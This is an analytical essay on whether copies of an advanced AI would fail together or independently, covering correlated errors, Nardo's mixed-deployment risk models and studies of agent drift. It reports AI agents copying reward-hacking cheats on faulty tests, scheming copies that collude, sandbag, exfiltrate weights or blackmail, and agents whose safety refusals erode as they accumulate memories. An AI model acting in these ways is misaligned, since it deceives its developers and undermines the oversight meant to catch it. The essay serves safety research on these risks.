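Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AIs will probably either all be aligned to about the same degree or all be misaligned. His reasons are partly economic. Training the first advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies instead of training a new system for each job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a rival. Those that do train their own, such as a government that doesn't want to rely on a foreign system, will imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive.

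Hubinger also expects the first system to help build later ones, which would tend to inherit its alignment, good or bad. More reckless developers may eventually build systems too, but he thinks those systems will be too far behind to pose an existential threat. He adds that this uniformity in alignment would make a warning before disaster less likely.

Much of this argument automatically applies to copies of a single AGI, since they all begin in the same state. It is a strong reason to expect correlation on the first day, but a weaker one after five years of separate learning. The point about successors could even reverse, because copies that had drifted apart might pass on their differences if each helped to train a new system.

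Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that one should always specify how the systems are alike. He expected them to have similar algorithms but different data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a system to its job, and he thought alignment would depend significantly on this data. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do all the tasks. After that, he said, the extra training directs the system to one of them and should leave its alignment unchanged.

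Hubinger's answer seems less convincing for a system that learns continually. *My AGI Threat Model* argues that an AGI that hears of a new technique, such as differentiating both sides of an equation, has to learn when the technique is worth using, so its values must keep changing along with its knowledge. Learning on the job would then do more than select an ability the system already had. Another commenter on Hubinger's post summarised a similar view as "homogeneous learning algorithms, heterogeneous trained models", and was inclined to think that fine-tuning can produce more or less a different model. The phrase fits a population of continual learners well, since every copy runs the same learning algorithm but becomes a different trained model.

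But the same algorithm could make copies drift in the same direction. Hubinger expects that if training goes wrong, it will tend to produce similar wrong goals each time, because the same process favours the same simple substitutes for what people wanted. If every copy gets a reward when its user approves, a copy in a hospital and one in a software firm might both come to value approval for its own sake, a dangerous goal they would share despite their different users and skills. The copies fail independently only to the extent that their separate experiences determine how their values change.

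Some technical evidence supports this possibility. In several studies, the predictions of separately trained neural networks varied more as the networks grew, then less once they were very large. Large networks trained on different samples of the same data can therefore end up much alike. But copies working at a hospital and a software firm would not be learning from samples of the same data, and networks that make similar predictions on a test may still have different values.

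Shah also pointed out that some people deceive others even though people are very much alike, in his view more alike than AI systems will be. People share an evolved design and grow up in broadly similar surroundings. This comparison supports the view that copies would come to differ in honesty as well as in skill. It is weaker for young copies because, unlike people, they start with identical adult minds.

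Despite his objection, Shah did expect AIs to be alike in alignment, because people would try to align them all. Among continual learners, that effort could also make the dangerous copies alike in being hard to detect. If the developer regularly gives every copy the same check and retrains those that fail, there will be fewer dangerous copies, but the check will miss all those that remain.

The correlation between the copies' failures therefore most likely starts close to 1 for any flaw already in the original, then falls as their experiences accumulate, unless the reward code pushes them all in the same direction. Each update applied to all the copies could raise it again, as could merging what they have learned. A developer might have good reasons for such updates and still be replacing many small, separate risks with one large, shared risk.

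### One flawed technique in every copy

The developer's alignment techniques are another shared cause, because they shape the starting state. Using several might help, since one could work where another failed. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail under the same conditions. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together one time in 10 billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, so they would protect no better than one.

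Even a small correlation removes most of the benefit. In the beta-binomial model, ten such safeguards with a correlation of 0.1 would all fail about once in 59,000 times. That is still much less often than a single safeguard would fail, but about 170,000 times as often as ten independent ones would all fail.

To find out how much real techniques might have in common, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

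1. Safety costs more, in money or performance, than developers are willing to pay.
2. AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
3. The AI learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
4. AIs that should be checking each other collude.
5. Narrow further training causes broad misbehaviour. For example, researchers who trained language models to write insecure code found that the models also behaved badly in unrelated areas.
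6. Judging whether a task was done well is about as hard as doing it.
7. What the AI learned in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Counting the entries in their summary gives:

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the AI's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
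| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the result | 2 |

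AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes. Human feedback has all of them except collusion, because it doesn't rely on one AI to judge another. These three methods are cheap and fit easily into current practice, so a developer might well combine them and get much less protection than they would expect from three methods. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because they share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. That failure mode affects every technique except Scientist AI, whose drawback is that it would probably be less capable than its competitors.

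The counts are rough. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of experiments. It is also not entirely consistent, because they treat iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their summary but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The counts also don't measure how likely each failure is. Two techniques that share one very likely failure mode could be a worse combination than two that share five unlikely ones.

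If one company releases a million copies of an AGI trained with these techniques, any flaw in the original will be in all of them. Some failures could still affect the copies separately. For instance, every copy might have a tendency to misbehave broadly after narrow training, but only certain jobs would provide the training that triggers it.

A developer could try to reduce the correlation by giving different techniques to different copies, but this would give up some protection. Suppose two techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, independently, and either is enough to keep a copy safe. If every copy gets both, there is a 1% chance that all are dangerous, and otherwise none are. If half the copies get one technique and half get the other, the chance that all are dangerous is still 1%, but the chance that at least half are rises to 19%. Combining the techniques in every copy is better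 in this case, provided they work together. Dung and Mai warn that some may not, since debate and iterated amplification assume that an AI acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas the usual methods add alignment afterwards.

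## How independent the failures of similar minds and programs are

Nobody can yet measure how often copies of a brain-like AGI would go wrong together. The nearest evidence comes from programs and animals that have some of the same common causes of failure. Separately written programs can share a specification, language models share much of their training text, AI agents can run on the same model with different memories, and cloned animals share their genes.

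### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on the same input and uses the output that the majority produce. The method's appeal depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each of two versions fails on one input in 10,000, both should fail on only one in 100 million.

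In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss their work with one another. Every version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

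The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Given how often each program failed, there would have been only about 126 such tests if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Many of the mistakes behind these failures were subtle. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the two arrangements that the check had to cover. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all occurred at both universities.

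By the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. If three programs chosen at random had voted, two or more of them would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, roughly one-nineteenth as many. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on only about 1 test in a million.

When one program failed a test, any other given program had about a 1.8% chance of failing it too, compared with 0.07% on an average test. That is a large increase, but it amounts to a correlation of only about 0.02 on the scale used earlier. No test made more than half of the 27 programs fail, but 21 of them failed at least once in the million tests. If a single failure could do irreparable harm, the number of programs that failed at least once would matter more than how often two programs failed the same test.

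The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, although the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggests that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults.

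Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. At those rates, joint failures are too rare to observe. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because their programs failed visibly and often enough over a million tests. A developer of AGI copies would have neither advantage if the failures were rare and the copies had reason to hide them.

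### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this by supposing that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers, out of a large imaginary population, whose program would fail on x. Two programmers chosen at random will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives:

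chance that both fail = p² + the variance of θ

Here p is the average of θ, which is also the failure rate of a typical program. If the programs failed independently, the chance that both fail would be just p². Eckhardt and Lee prove that this happens only when essentially all inputs are equally hard, meaning that θ is the same for each. The reasoning is the same as in the beta-binomial model, except that the shared draw is the difficulty of the input.

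If all programs fail on the same 1% of inputs, two of them fail together on 1% of inputs, compared with 0.01% under independence. Most real cases probably lie somewhere between. In each row of this table, a typical program fails on 1% of inputs:

| Which inputs cause failures | Two programs both fail | A majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of programs | 0.01% | 0.03% |
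| 10% of inputs defeat 10% of programs | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% of inputs defeat half the programs | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% of inputs defeat 80% of programs | 0.8% | 1.12% |
| 1% of inputs defeat all programs | 1% | 1% |

In the fourth row, three programs voting do worse than one program alone, because the vote is usually wrong on inputs that most programs get wrong. Adding more programs makes a wrong vote on those inputs more likely. Using several programs helps only to the extent that failures come from inputs that most programs handle correctly.

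For copies of an AGI, an "input" could be a persuasive argument, a chance to cheat without being caught, or a year of working for a dishonest client. Copies that started out identical would probably find many of the same situations hard, until some learned a defence that others lacked.

In the original theory, the programs do not change. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends it to programs that improve through debugging, and examines whether testing makes the versions less diverse as it makes each one more reliable. A regular check applied to every copy of an AI might have the same effect.

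### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made similar measurements on language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

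Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

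These figures cover only questions that both models missed, so they do not show how often two models miss the same question. People would probably also agree on some wrong answers, since question writers try to make them tempting. Kim and colleagues simulated one practical consequence, in hiring. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model ranked highest. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had picked a quarter of the applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error, but using many models did not give applicants many independent chances.

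Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend held across two sets of questions and the subjects within them. The trend is a correlation among multiple-choice results from models that are now old, so it may not hold for newer ones.

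A more recent test suggests that shared errors are still common. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

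Shared errors also make models worse at checking each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Such a bias would weaken the checking that the diversity argument relies on.

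Not every difference between models makes their failures more independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study from September 2026, compared two kinds of difference, using 50 answers per model from 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. One measure was how much the answers differed in meaning. The other used file compression, because two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To exclude patterns that came only from using the same characters, the researchers repeated the calculation with the bytes in random order and subtracted the part that this explained.

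They then compared both measures with how often the same models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose writing had fewer patterns in common tended to share fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for ability and similarity in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The rate of shared errors above chance was about half as high in the most diverse pairs by this measure (0.086) as in the least diverse (0.167), but it hardly differed between the pairs with the most and least difference in meaning.

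The association is weak, and the study did not test whether choosing diverse models would make a group more reliable. Even the most diverse pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Still, the association is a reason for caution about judging diversity by what AIs say, because a population of copies could express a wide range of opinions and have the same weaknesses.

None of the studies in this group measured copies of one model. Different companies train their models separately, although on overlapping text and with similar methods. Copies would have far more in common at first, so their early failures would probably be more alike than these figures suggest. The models learned nothing between questions, so the results don't show how quickly copies would diverge. Choosing a wrong exam answer is also very different from acquiring a dangerous value.

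### What happens when copies read each other's work

All these comparisons treat the models separately, but copies in real use could also spread failures to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how strong this effect can be. In 14 of the 17 experiments, every agent was an instance of the same OpenAI model with the same fixed weights, so the agents were copies that did not learn permanently.

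Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions were to report any such fault and not to write code just to satisfy the test. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a file showing what each member had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

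The effect also appeared in larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Contact of this kind can combine the dangers that the two arguments describe. If 16 agents work separately and each has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats, but almost no chance that most do. If they can all see the first accepted cheat, that one cheat can be enough to lead nearly the whole team to cheat.

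A shared instruction could have a similar effect even when agents had no contact with each other. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had neither that sentence nor any teammates' work to read.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheat also showed the other agents a method that worked when honest code could not, so some of the copying may have been ordinary problem-solving. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

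The habit was not very persistent either. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, nobody cheated on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that entered a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects, which is the more important question for copies that never stop learning.

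### Agents whose memories make them less safe

Some experiments have followed agents as they accumulate experience. Most of these agents learn by writing notes, not by changing their weights. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university. Each assistant handled about 4,000 routine, non-malicious requests. At regular intervals, the researchers gave it the same 40 test requests and compared its replies with those of the same model without a memory.

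The assistants committed more violations as their memories grew. A violation might be answering a diabetic patient's question using another patient's records. With memory designs that searched the whole history, violations due to memory reached 30% to 50% of test requests. With a design that relied on recent material, they mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so rates in ordinary use would be lower.

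In tests of agents that can use a computer's files and programs, all seven combinations of model and platform exposed more passwords and other credentials as harmless notes accumulated, and no agent pointed out the problem.

When the researchers shuffled the order of the earlier requests, some memory designs did better, but the upward trend remained. An assistant's experiences mattered more than their order. Two copies that did similar work in a different order would therefore probably develop similar problems, while copies with very different jobs would be more likely to develop different ones.

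The same study includes an example of a common cause of failure that requires no learning. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave agents the real emails of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated as the collapse approached, even for an agent with no memory, partly because the emails grew more numerous and more sensitive. If a thousand copies worked for a company in crisis, many might start to fail at once even though none had changed.

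Memories can also push an agent in a particular direction. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's personal traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, then had them do tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. All eight models let the memories affect the settings they chose. The rate of degraded settings was between 38% and 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The direction of the effect depended on the user, so one copy might become too frugal and another too hasty.

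In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the largest changes in safety. They let a coding agent work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. With these notes available, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

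Shao and colleagues also studied models that changed their own weights by inventing tasks and training on them, which is closer to the way a brain-like AGI would learn. All of these models became less safe on the researchers' tests. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. An agent that trained itself to use a computer no longer refused harmful instructions it had refused before, and it stopped avoiding suspicious websites.

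The separate learners all became less safe, which suggests that drift can have a common direction. That would make copies' failures more correlated. But random drift could produce the same result, because an agent that already refuses 99.4% of harmful requests has almost no room to improve, so nearly any change will look like a decline. Independent random changes could therefore make all the copies worse and still leave each with different faults.

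The most direct test would be to start the same agent many times, run each copy separately, and compare how safe the copies become. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, did something similar, but measured social behaviour instead of safety. They created 50 agents with different personalities and let them write their own memories and communicate freely on simulated social media. They ran the simulation ten times from identical starting conditions, so each agent in effect had ten copies with different histories.

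The ten worlds turned out much alike. Of 37 measures of the worlds and the behaviour in them, 32 were stable from run to run. In every world, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into a few lasting relationships. Some of the same pairs formed in at least five worlds, and there were 2.7 times as many of these pairs as one would expect from how sociable the individual agents were. The common starting point therefore continued to influence even which agents formed relationships with each other.

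An agent's experiences also affected its personality. Alisch and colleagues exchanged the memories of one strongly authoritarian agent with those of 20 others. On a set of personality tests, receiving the other's memories moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the other's results. Exchanging the descriptions that defined their original personalities had slightly less effect.

These runs lasted about 65 simulated hours, and the agents had no tasks. All the exchanges involved the same authoritarian agent, and the repeated pairings were clear only in the main version of the experiment. An AGI copy that worked in a hospital for five years would have much longer to move away from its starting point, and would learn through changes to the system itself rather than through notes.

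### Animals with identical genes

Genetically identical animals offer a comparison with real brains, which do learn continually. In *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice* (2013), Julia Freund and colleagues used electronic tags to track 40 mice for three months in a large shared enclosure with plenty to explore. The mice increasingly differed in how widely they roamed. Those that explored more also tended to grow more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory.

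Although the mice shared an enclosure, their experiences differed. One might find a good sleeping place early on and another might lose a fight, and such small differences could lead to larger ones. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), David Bierbach and colleagues tried to remove even these differences. They placed newborn Amazon mollies, which are clones of their mother, alone in almost identical tanks and later found that the fish still differed consistently in their behaviour. Fish that had spent longer with others before being separated did not differ more. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that individuality may be an unavoidable and perhaps unpredictable result of development.

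Brains with the same genetic design can therefore come to behave differently, even in very similar surroundings. In Byrnes's terms, the animals had the same genetic instructions for their reward systems but did not all develop the same habits. This makes it less plausible that copies of a brain-like AGI would stay alike for years in completely different jobs.

Copies of an AI might diverge less than cloned fish do, or more. They might diverge less because they can start out exactly the same, whereas chance affects how each clone's brain grows. The copies also start out already trained, with knowledge and habits that may be harder to change than those of a newborn fish. They might diverge more because a hospital and a software firm differ far more than two identical tanks do.

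The differences that Freund, Bierbach and their colleagues measured are closer to temperament or style than to final goals. A mouse that roams widely and one that stays near its nest may both be looking for food, warmth and safety. Neither experiment shows that the animals came to want different things, and they leave open how far the values of separate copies would diverge.

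## When variety lowers the risk and when it raises it

Differences in values among copies can lower or raise the risk, depending on how fast the danger grows as more copies turn dangerous. If a population with 10% dangerous copies is nearly as safe as one with none, a developer should want variety, because it makes it unlikely that all the copies will be dangerous. But if having 10% dangerous copies is nearly as bad as having 100%, the developer should want the copies to stay alike, because then they would most likely all be safe.

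Nardo (2026) expresses this with a danger function, d(x), in *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment*, a blog post on running several different AI models instead of many instances of one. The function gives the chance of catastrophe when a share x of the AIs is dangerous. Its curve starts at zero because Nardo assumes that a population without dangerous AIs causes no catastrophe.

If the curve is a straight line, every additional dangerous copy adds the same amount of risk. *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an earlier post by Nardo, gives an example in which the developer picks a copy at random to make a single critical decision, and catastrophe follows if that copy is dangerous. A convex curve is almost flat at first and then gets steeper, so a few dangerous copies add little risk and most of the risk comes from having very many. A concave curve climbs steeply and then levels off, so the first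 few dangerous copies add most of the risk.

### The arithmetic for two copies

Suppose there are two copies, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and catastrophe is certain if both are. If the copies always turn out alike, both are dangerous 10% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If they are independent, both are dangerous 1% of the time and exactly one is dangerous 18% of the time. The risk is then 1% plus 18% of d(½), the chance of catastrophe when half the population is dangerous.

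The two risks are equal if d(½) is 50%. If the danger function is x², which is convex, d(½) is 25% and independence lowers the risk to 5.5%. If it is √x, which is concave, d(½) is 71% and independence raises the risk to 13.7%.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds that a convex function's average over varying values is at least as large as its value at their average. For a concave function, the reverse holds. *Performance in a variable world* gives a biological example of the concave case, in which an organism whose body temperature alternates between 21°C at night and 31°C by day performs worse on average than it would at a steady 26°C. Similarly, if the danger function is concave, a population that is either all safe or all dangerous carries less risk than one that always contains the same modest share of dangerous copies.

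The result extends to any number of copies. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, review a theorem about the sum of many uncertain parts. If the odds for each part are fixed, the average of any convex function of the total is largest when all the parts rise and fall together. Uniform copies are therefore the worst possible arrangement if the danger function is convex and the best if it is concave.

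The chance of at least one failure is highest when no two failures can happen at once, not when failures are independent. Meilijson (2026) uses this fact in *Convex bounds for last passage percolation with dependent identically distributed weights*. Yin and Zhu (2016) explain in *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums* that the average of a convex function of the number of failures is also smallest in this case. For 1,000 copies that each have a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous copy is 0.05% if they are all alike, 39% if they are independent, and 50% if no two can be dangerous together.

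### A shared cause with individual exceptions

Real copies would fall between perfectly alike and independent. Nardo models this by supposing that one base training process produces "scheming" AIs, which secretly work against their developers, with chance p. Each AI then has a chance ε of turning out the opposite of the base, so a dangerous base can yield some safe AIs and a safe base can yield some dangerous ones. When ε is zero, all the AIs are alike, and when it is 50%, each one is a separate coin toss.

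In a large population, the dangerous share will be close to 1 − ε if the base is dangerous and close to ε if it is safe. Nardo gives the danger function the form c·x^η. Here c is the chance of catastrophe if every AI is dangerous, and η sets the shape: above 1 the function is convex, at 1 it is straight, and below 1 it is concave. Combining the two cases gives:

chance of catastrophe = p·c·(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)·c·ε^η

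For p = 10% and c = 1:

| Chance of departing from the base (ε) | Each AI's own chance of being dangerous | Risk if η = ½ | Risk if η = 1 | Risk if η = 2 | Risk if η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 19% | 10.8% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 38% | 18% | 9% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 34% | 58% | 34% | 13% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |

When η is 2, variety can at best reduce the risk from 10% to 9%. When η is 4, the lowest possible risk is about 3%, at an ε of roughly 32%. The effect of variety is much more lopsided in the concave column, where even a 1% chance of departing from the base almost doubles the risk.

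The gains are small partly because raising ε not only makes the AIs less alike but also makes each one more likely to be dangerous, since most bases are safe and departures from a safe base are for the worse. At the best setting for η = 4, each AI has a 36% chance of being dangerous, and the population is safer only because populations in which every AI is dangerous are so rare. If each AI's chance of being dangerous could stay at 10% while the AIs became fully independent, the risk would be 1% for η = 2 and 0.01% for η = 4, but it would still rise to 32% for η = ½.

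Variety also helps less when the base is more trustworthy. For η = 2, the best ε equals p, and the resulting risk is p(1 − p). If p is 1%, variety can lower the risk only to 0.99%. With the same p and η = 4, it can lower the risk to about 0.56%, a much smaller proportional reduction than when p is 10%.

Nardo concludes that if the function is convex, some variety always helps, up to an optimum beyond which more does harm, and that if the function is concave, any variety hurts. The second conclusion holds only if p is below 50%. With a p of 90% and an η of ½, raising ε to 50% would lower the risk from 90% to 71%, because each AI would become much less likely to be dangerous, though no one should release the system in that situation.

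A developer could try to set the AIs' variety at the optimum, but nobody would choose how far continual learners drift. When η is 2, a varied population is worse off than a uniform one once ε passes 20%.

Real drift may also be more likely to make a safe AI dangerous than to make a dangerous one safe. Nardo's model treats the two changes as equally likely, but Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal suggest that far more goals may be compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. A dangerous copy might also avoid experiences that could change its goals, since keeping those goals would help it achieve them. If drift never made a dangerous copy safe, every copy of a dangerous original would be dangerous, and the risk for c = 1 would be p + (1 − p)·ε^η, which is higher than p for any shape of danger function. Drift can therefore hedge against a flawed original only if it sometimes repairs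 the flaw.

*The Case for Mixed Deployment* gives a different example, in which variety comes from adding nine suspicious types of AI to one trusted type. There is a 20% chance that all ten types are dangerous and a 20% chance that none are. In the remaining 60% of cases, the trusted type has a 10% chance of being dangerous and each suspicious type has an independent 20% chance.

Using only the trusted type gives a 26% risk. With a strongly convex danger function (η = 5), the best mixture is about one-fifth trusted AIs and lowers the risk to about 20%. So the mixture removes nearly all of the danger specific to the trusted type, but none of the danger that every type fails together. With a linear danger function, the same mixture would raise the risk to about 31%.

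### Which way the curve bends

Nardo expects the danger function to be convex, mainly because a few honest AIs could do a great deal to expose the rest. They could reveal the signals that dangerous AIs use to coordinate, point out flaws hidden in apparently safe code, or do their best on tests where the others pretend to be less capable. Even if two AIs accused each other and neither could be proved right, people would learn that at least one of them was dangerous, which might persuade them to spend more on safety.

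Nardo also lists ways a dangerous minority could cause a catastrophe despite an honest majority. It might leak secrets, blackmail people or corrupt the data used to train future models, and for some research tasks, sabotaging 5% of the work might be enough. Nardo considers leaks, research sabotage and blackmail the strongest reasons to expect a concave function but hopes developers can find practical ways to limit them. On balance, Nardo thinks it more likely that one good AI is enough for safety than that one bad AI is enough for catastrophe.

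These reasons mostly concern populations with many dangerous AIs. For instance, Nardo argues in a summary that a population in which half the AIs scheme is much closer in risk to one with no schemers than to one made up entirely of schemers. That may be right, but if each copy in a large population independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 1% of the copies will almost always be dangerous. The population's chance of causing a catastrophe is therefore about d(1%), while a uniform population's is 1% of d(100%). If a wholly dangerous population is certain to cause a catastrophe, variety helps only if ten dangerous copies in a thousand have less than a 1% chance of causing one.

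The curve could easily rise steeply for the first few dangerous copies, because each could attempt something drastic alone, then stay nearly flat and rise again only when too few honest copies were left to expose them. In that case, Nardo's arguments about honest minorities would be correct, but independent copies would still be more dangerous than uniform ones.

A commenter on *The Case for Mixed Deployment* doubted the convexity even for evenly mixed populations. Suppose a wholly dangerous population has a 30% chance of smuggling its weights out of the company. If there is an even chance that the whole population is dangerous, the risk is 15%, so a population in which dangerous AIs take half the actions is safer only if its risk is below 15%. The commenter suspected that halving the dangerous AIs' opportunities would reduce the risk very little. Having safe AIs watch the dangerous ones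 would probably help more, but the commenter was unsure whether it would halve the risk and suggested experiments to test this. The commenter still favoured mixed populations, partly because a developer can stop using whichever AI begins to look suspicious.

A danger function also treats all dangerous AIs as interchangeable. Nardo acknowledges that different kinds of dangerous AI might have incompatible goals and find it harder to coordinate, but leaves this out of the model, which makes the case for variety conservative. Whether drifting copies would find it harder to coordinate depends on the goals they acquire. A hundred copies might get in one another's way if each had acquired a different obsession, but might not if all had learned to value users' approval for its own sake.

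### How capable a lone copy can be before variety stops paying

A simpler calculation, not in Nardo's posts, avoids guessing the shape of the whole curve. Suppose there are N copies, each with a small chance p of being dangerous, and a dangerous majority always causes a catastrophe. If the dangerous copies are not a majority, each acts alone and has a chance q of causing one.

If the copies are all alike, the risk is simply p. If they are independent, a dangerous majority is practically impossible in a large population, but there are about Np dangerous copies on average and each succeeds with chance q. As long as the result is small, the risk is about Npq. Variety lowers the risk if Npq is less than p, and dividing both sides by Np gives:

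variety pays if q is below about 1/N

The chance that a copy turns dangerous cancels out. Making every copy ten times less likely to turn dangerous would make both kinds of population about ten times safer, but would not change which is better. In this table p is 1%, so a uniform population would have a risk of 1% whatever its size:

| Solo success chance (q) | Risk with 10 independent copies | Risk with 1,000 | Risk with 1,000,000 |
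|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 1% |

With ten copies, variety would be worthwhile even if a lone dangerous copy had a 5% chance of success, but with a million, that chance would have to be below one in a million. Developers expect to run enough copies to make this condition very strict.

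The threshold could be easier to meet if q fell as N grew. A copy that controls a millionth of a company's computing power may be able to do less with it than a copy that controls a tenth, and more copies may be around to notice what it does. Variety could then lower the risk in a population of any size, if q fell faster than 1/N. But some kinds of harm might need only one capable agent, and for those q would hardly depend on N. Whether a lone copy could cause such harm depends on biology, computer security and the copy's abilities.

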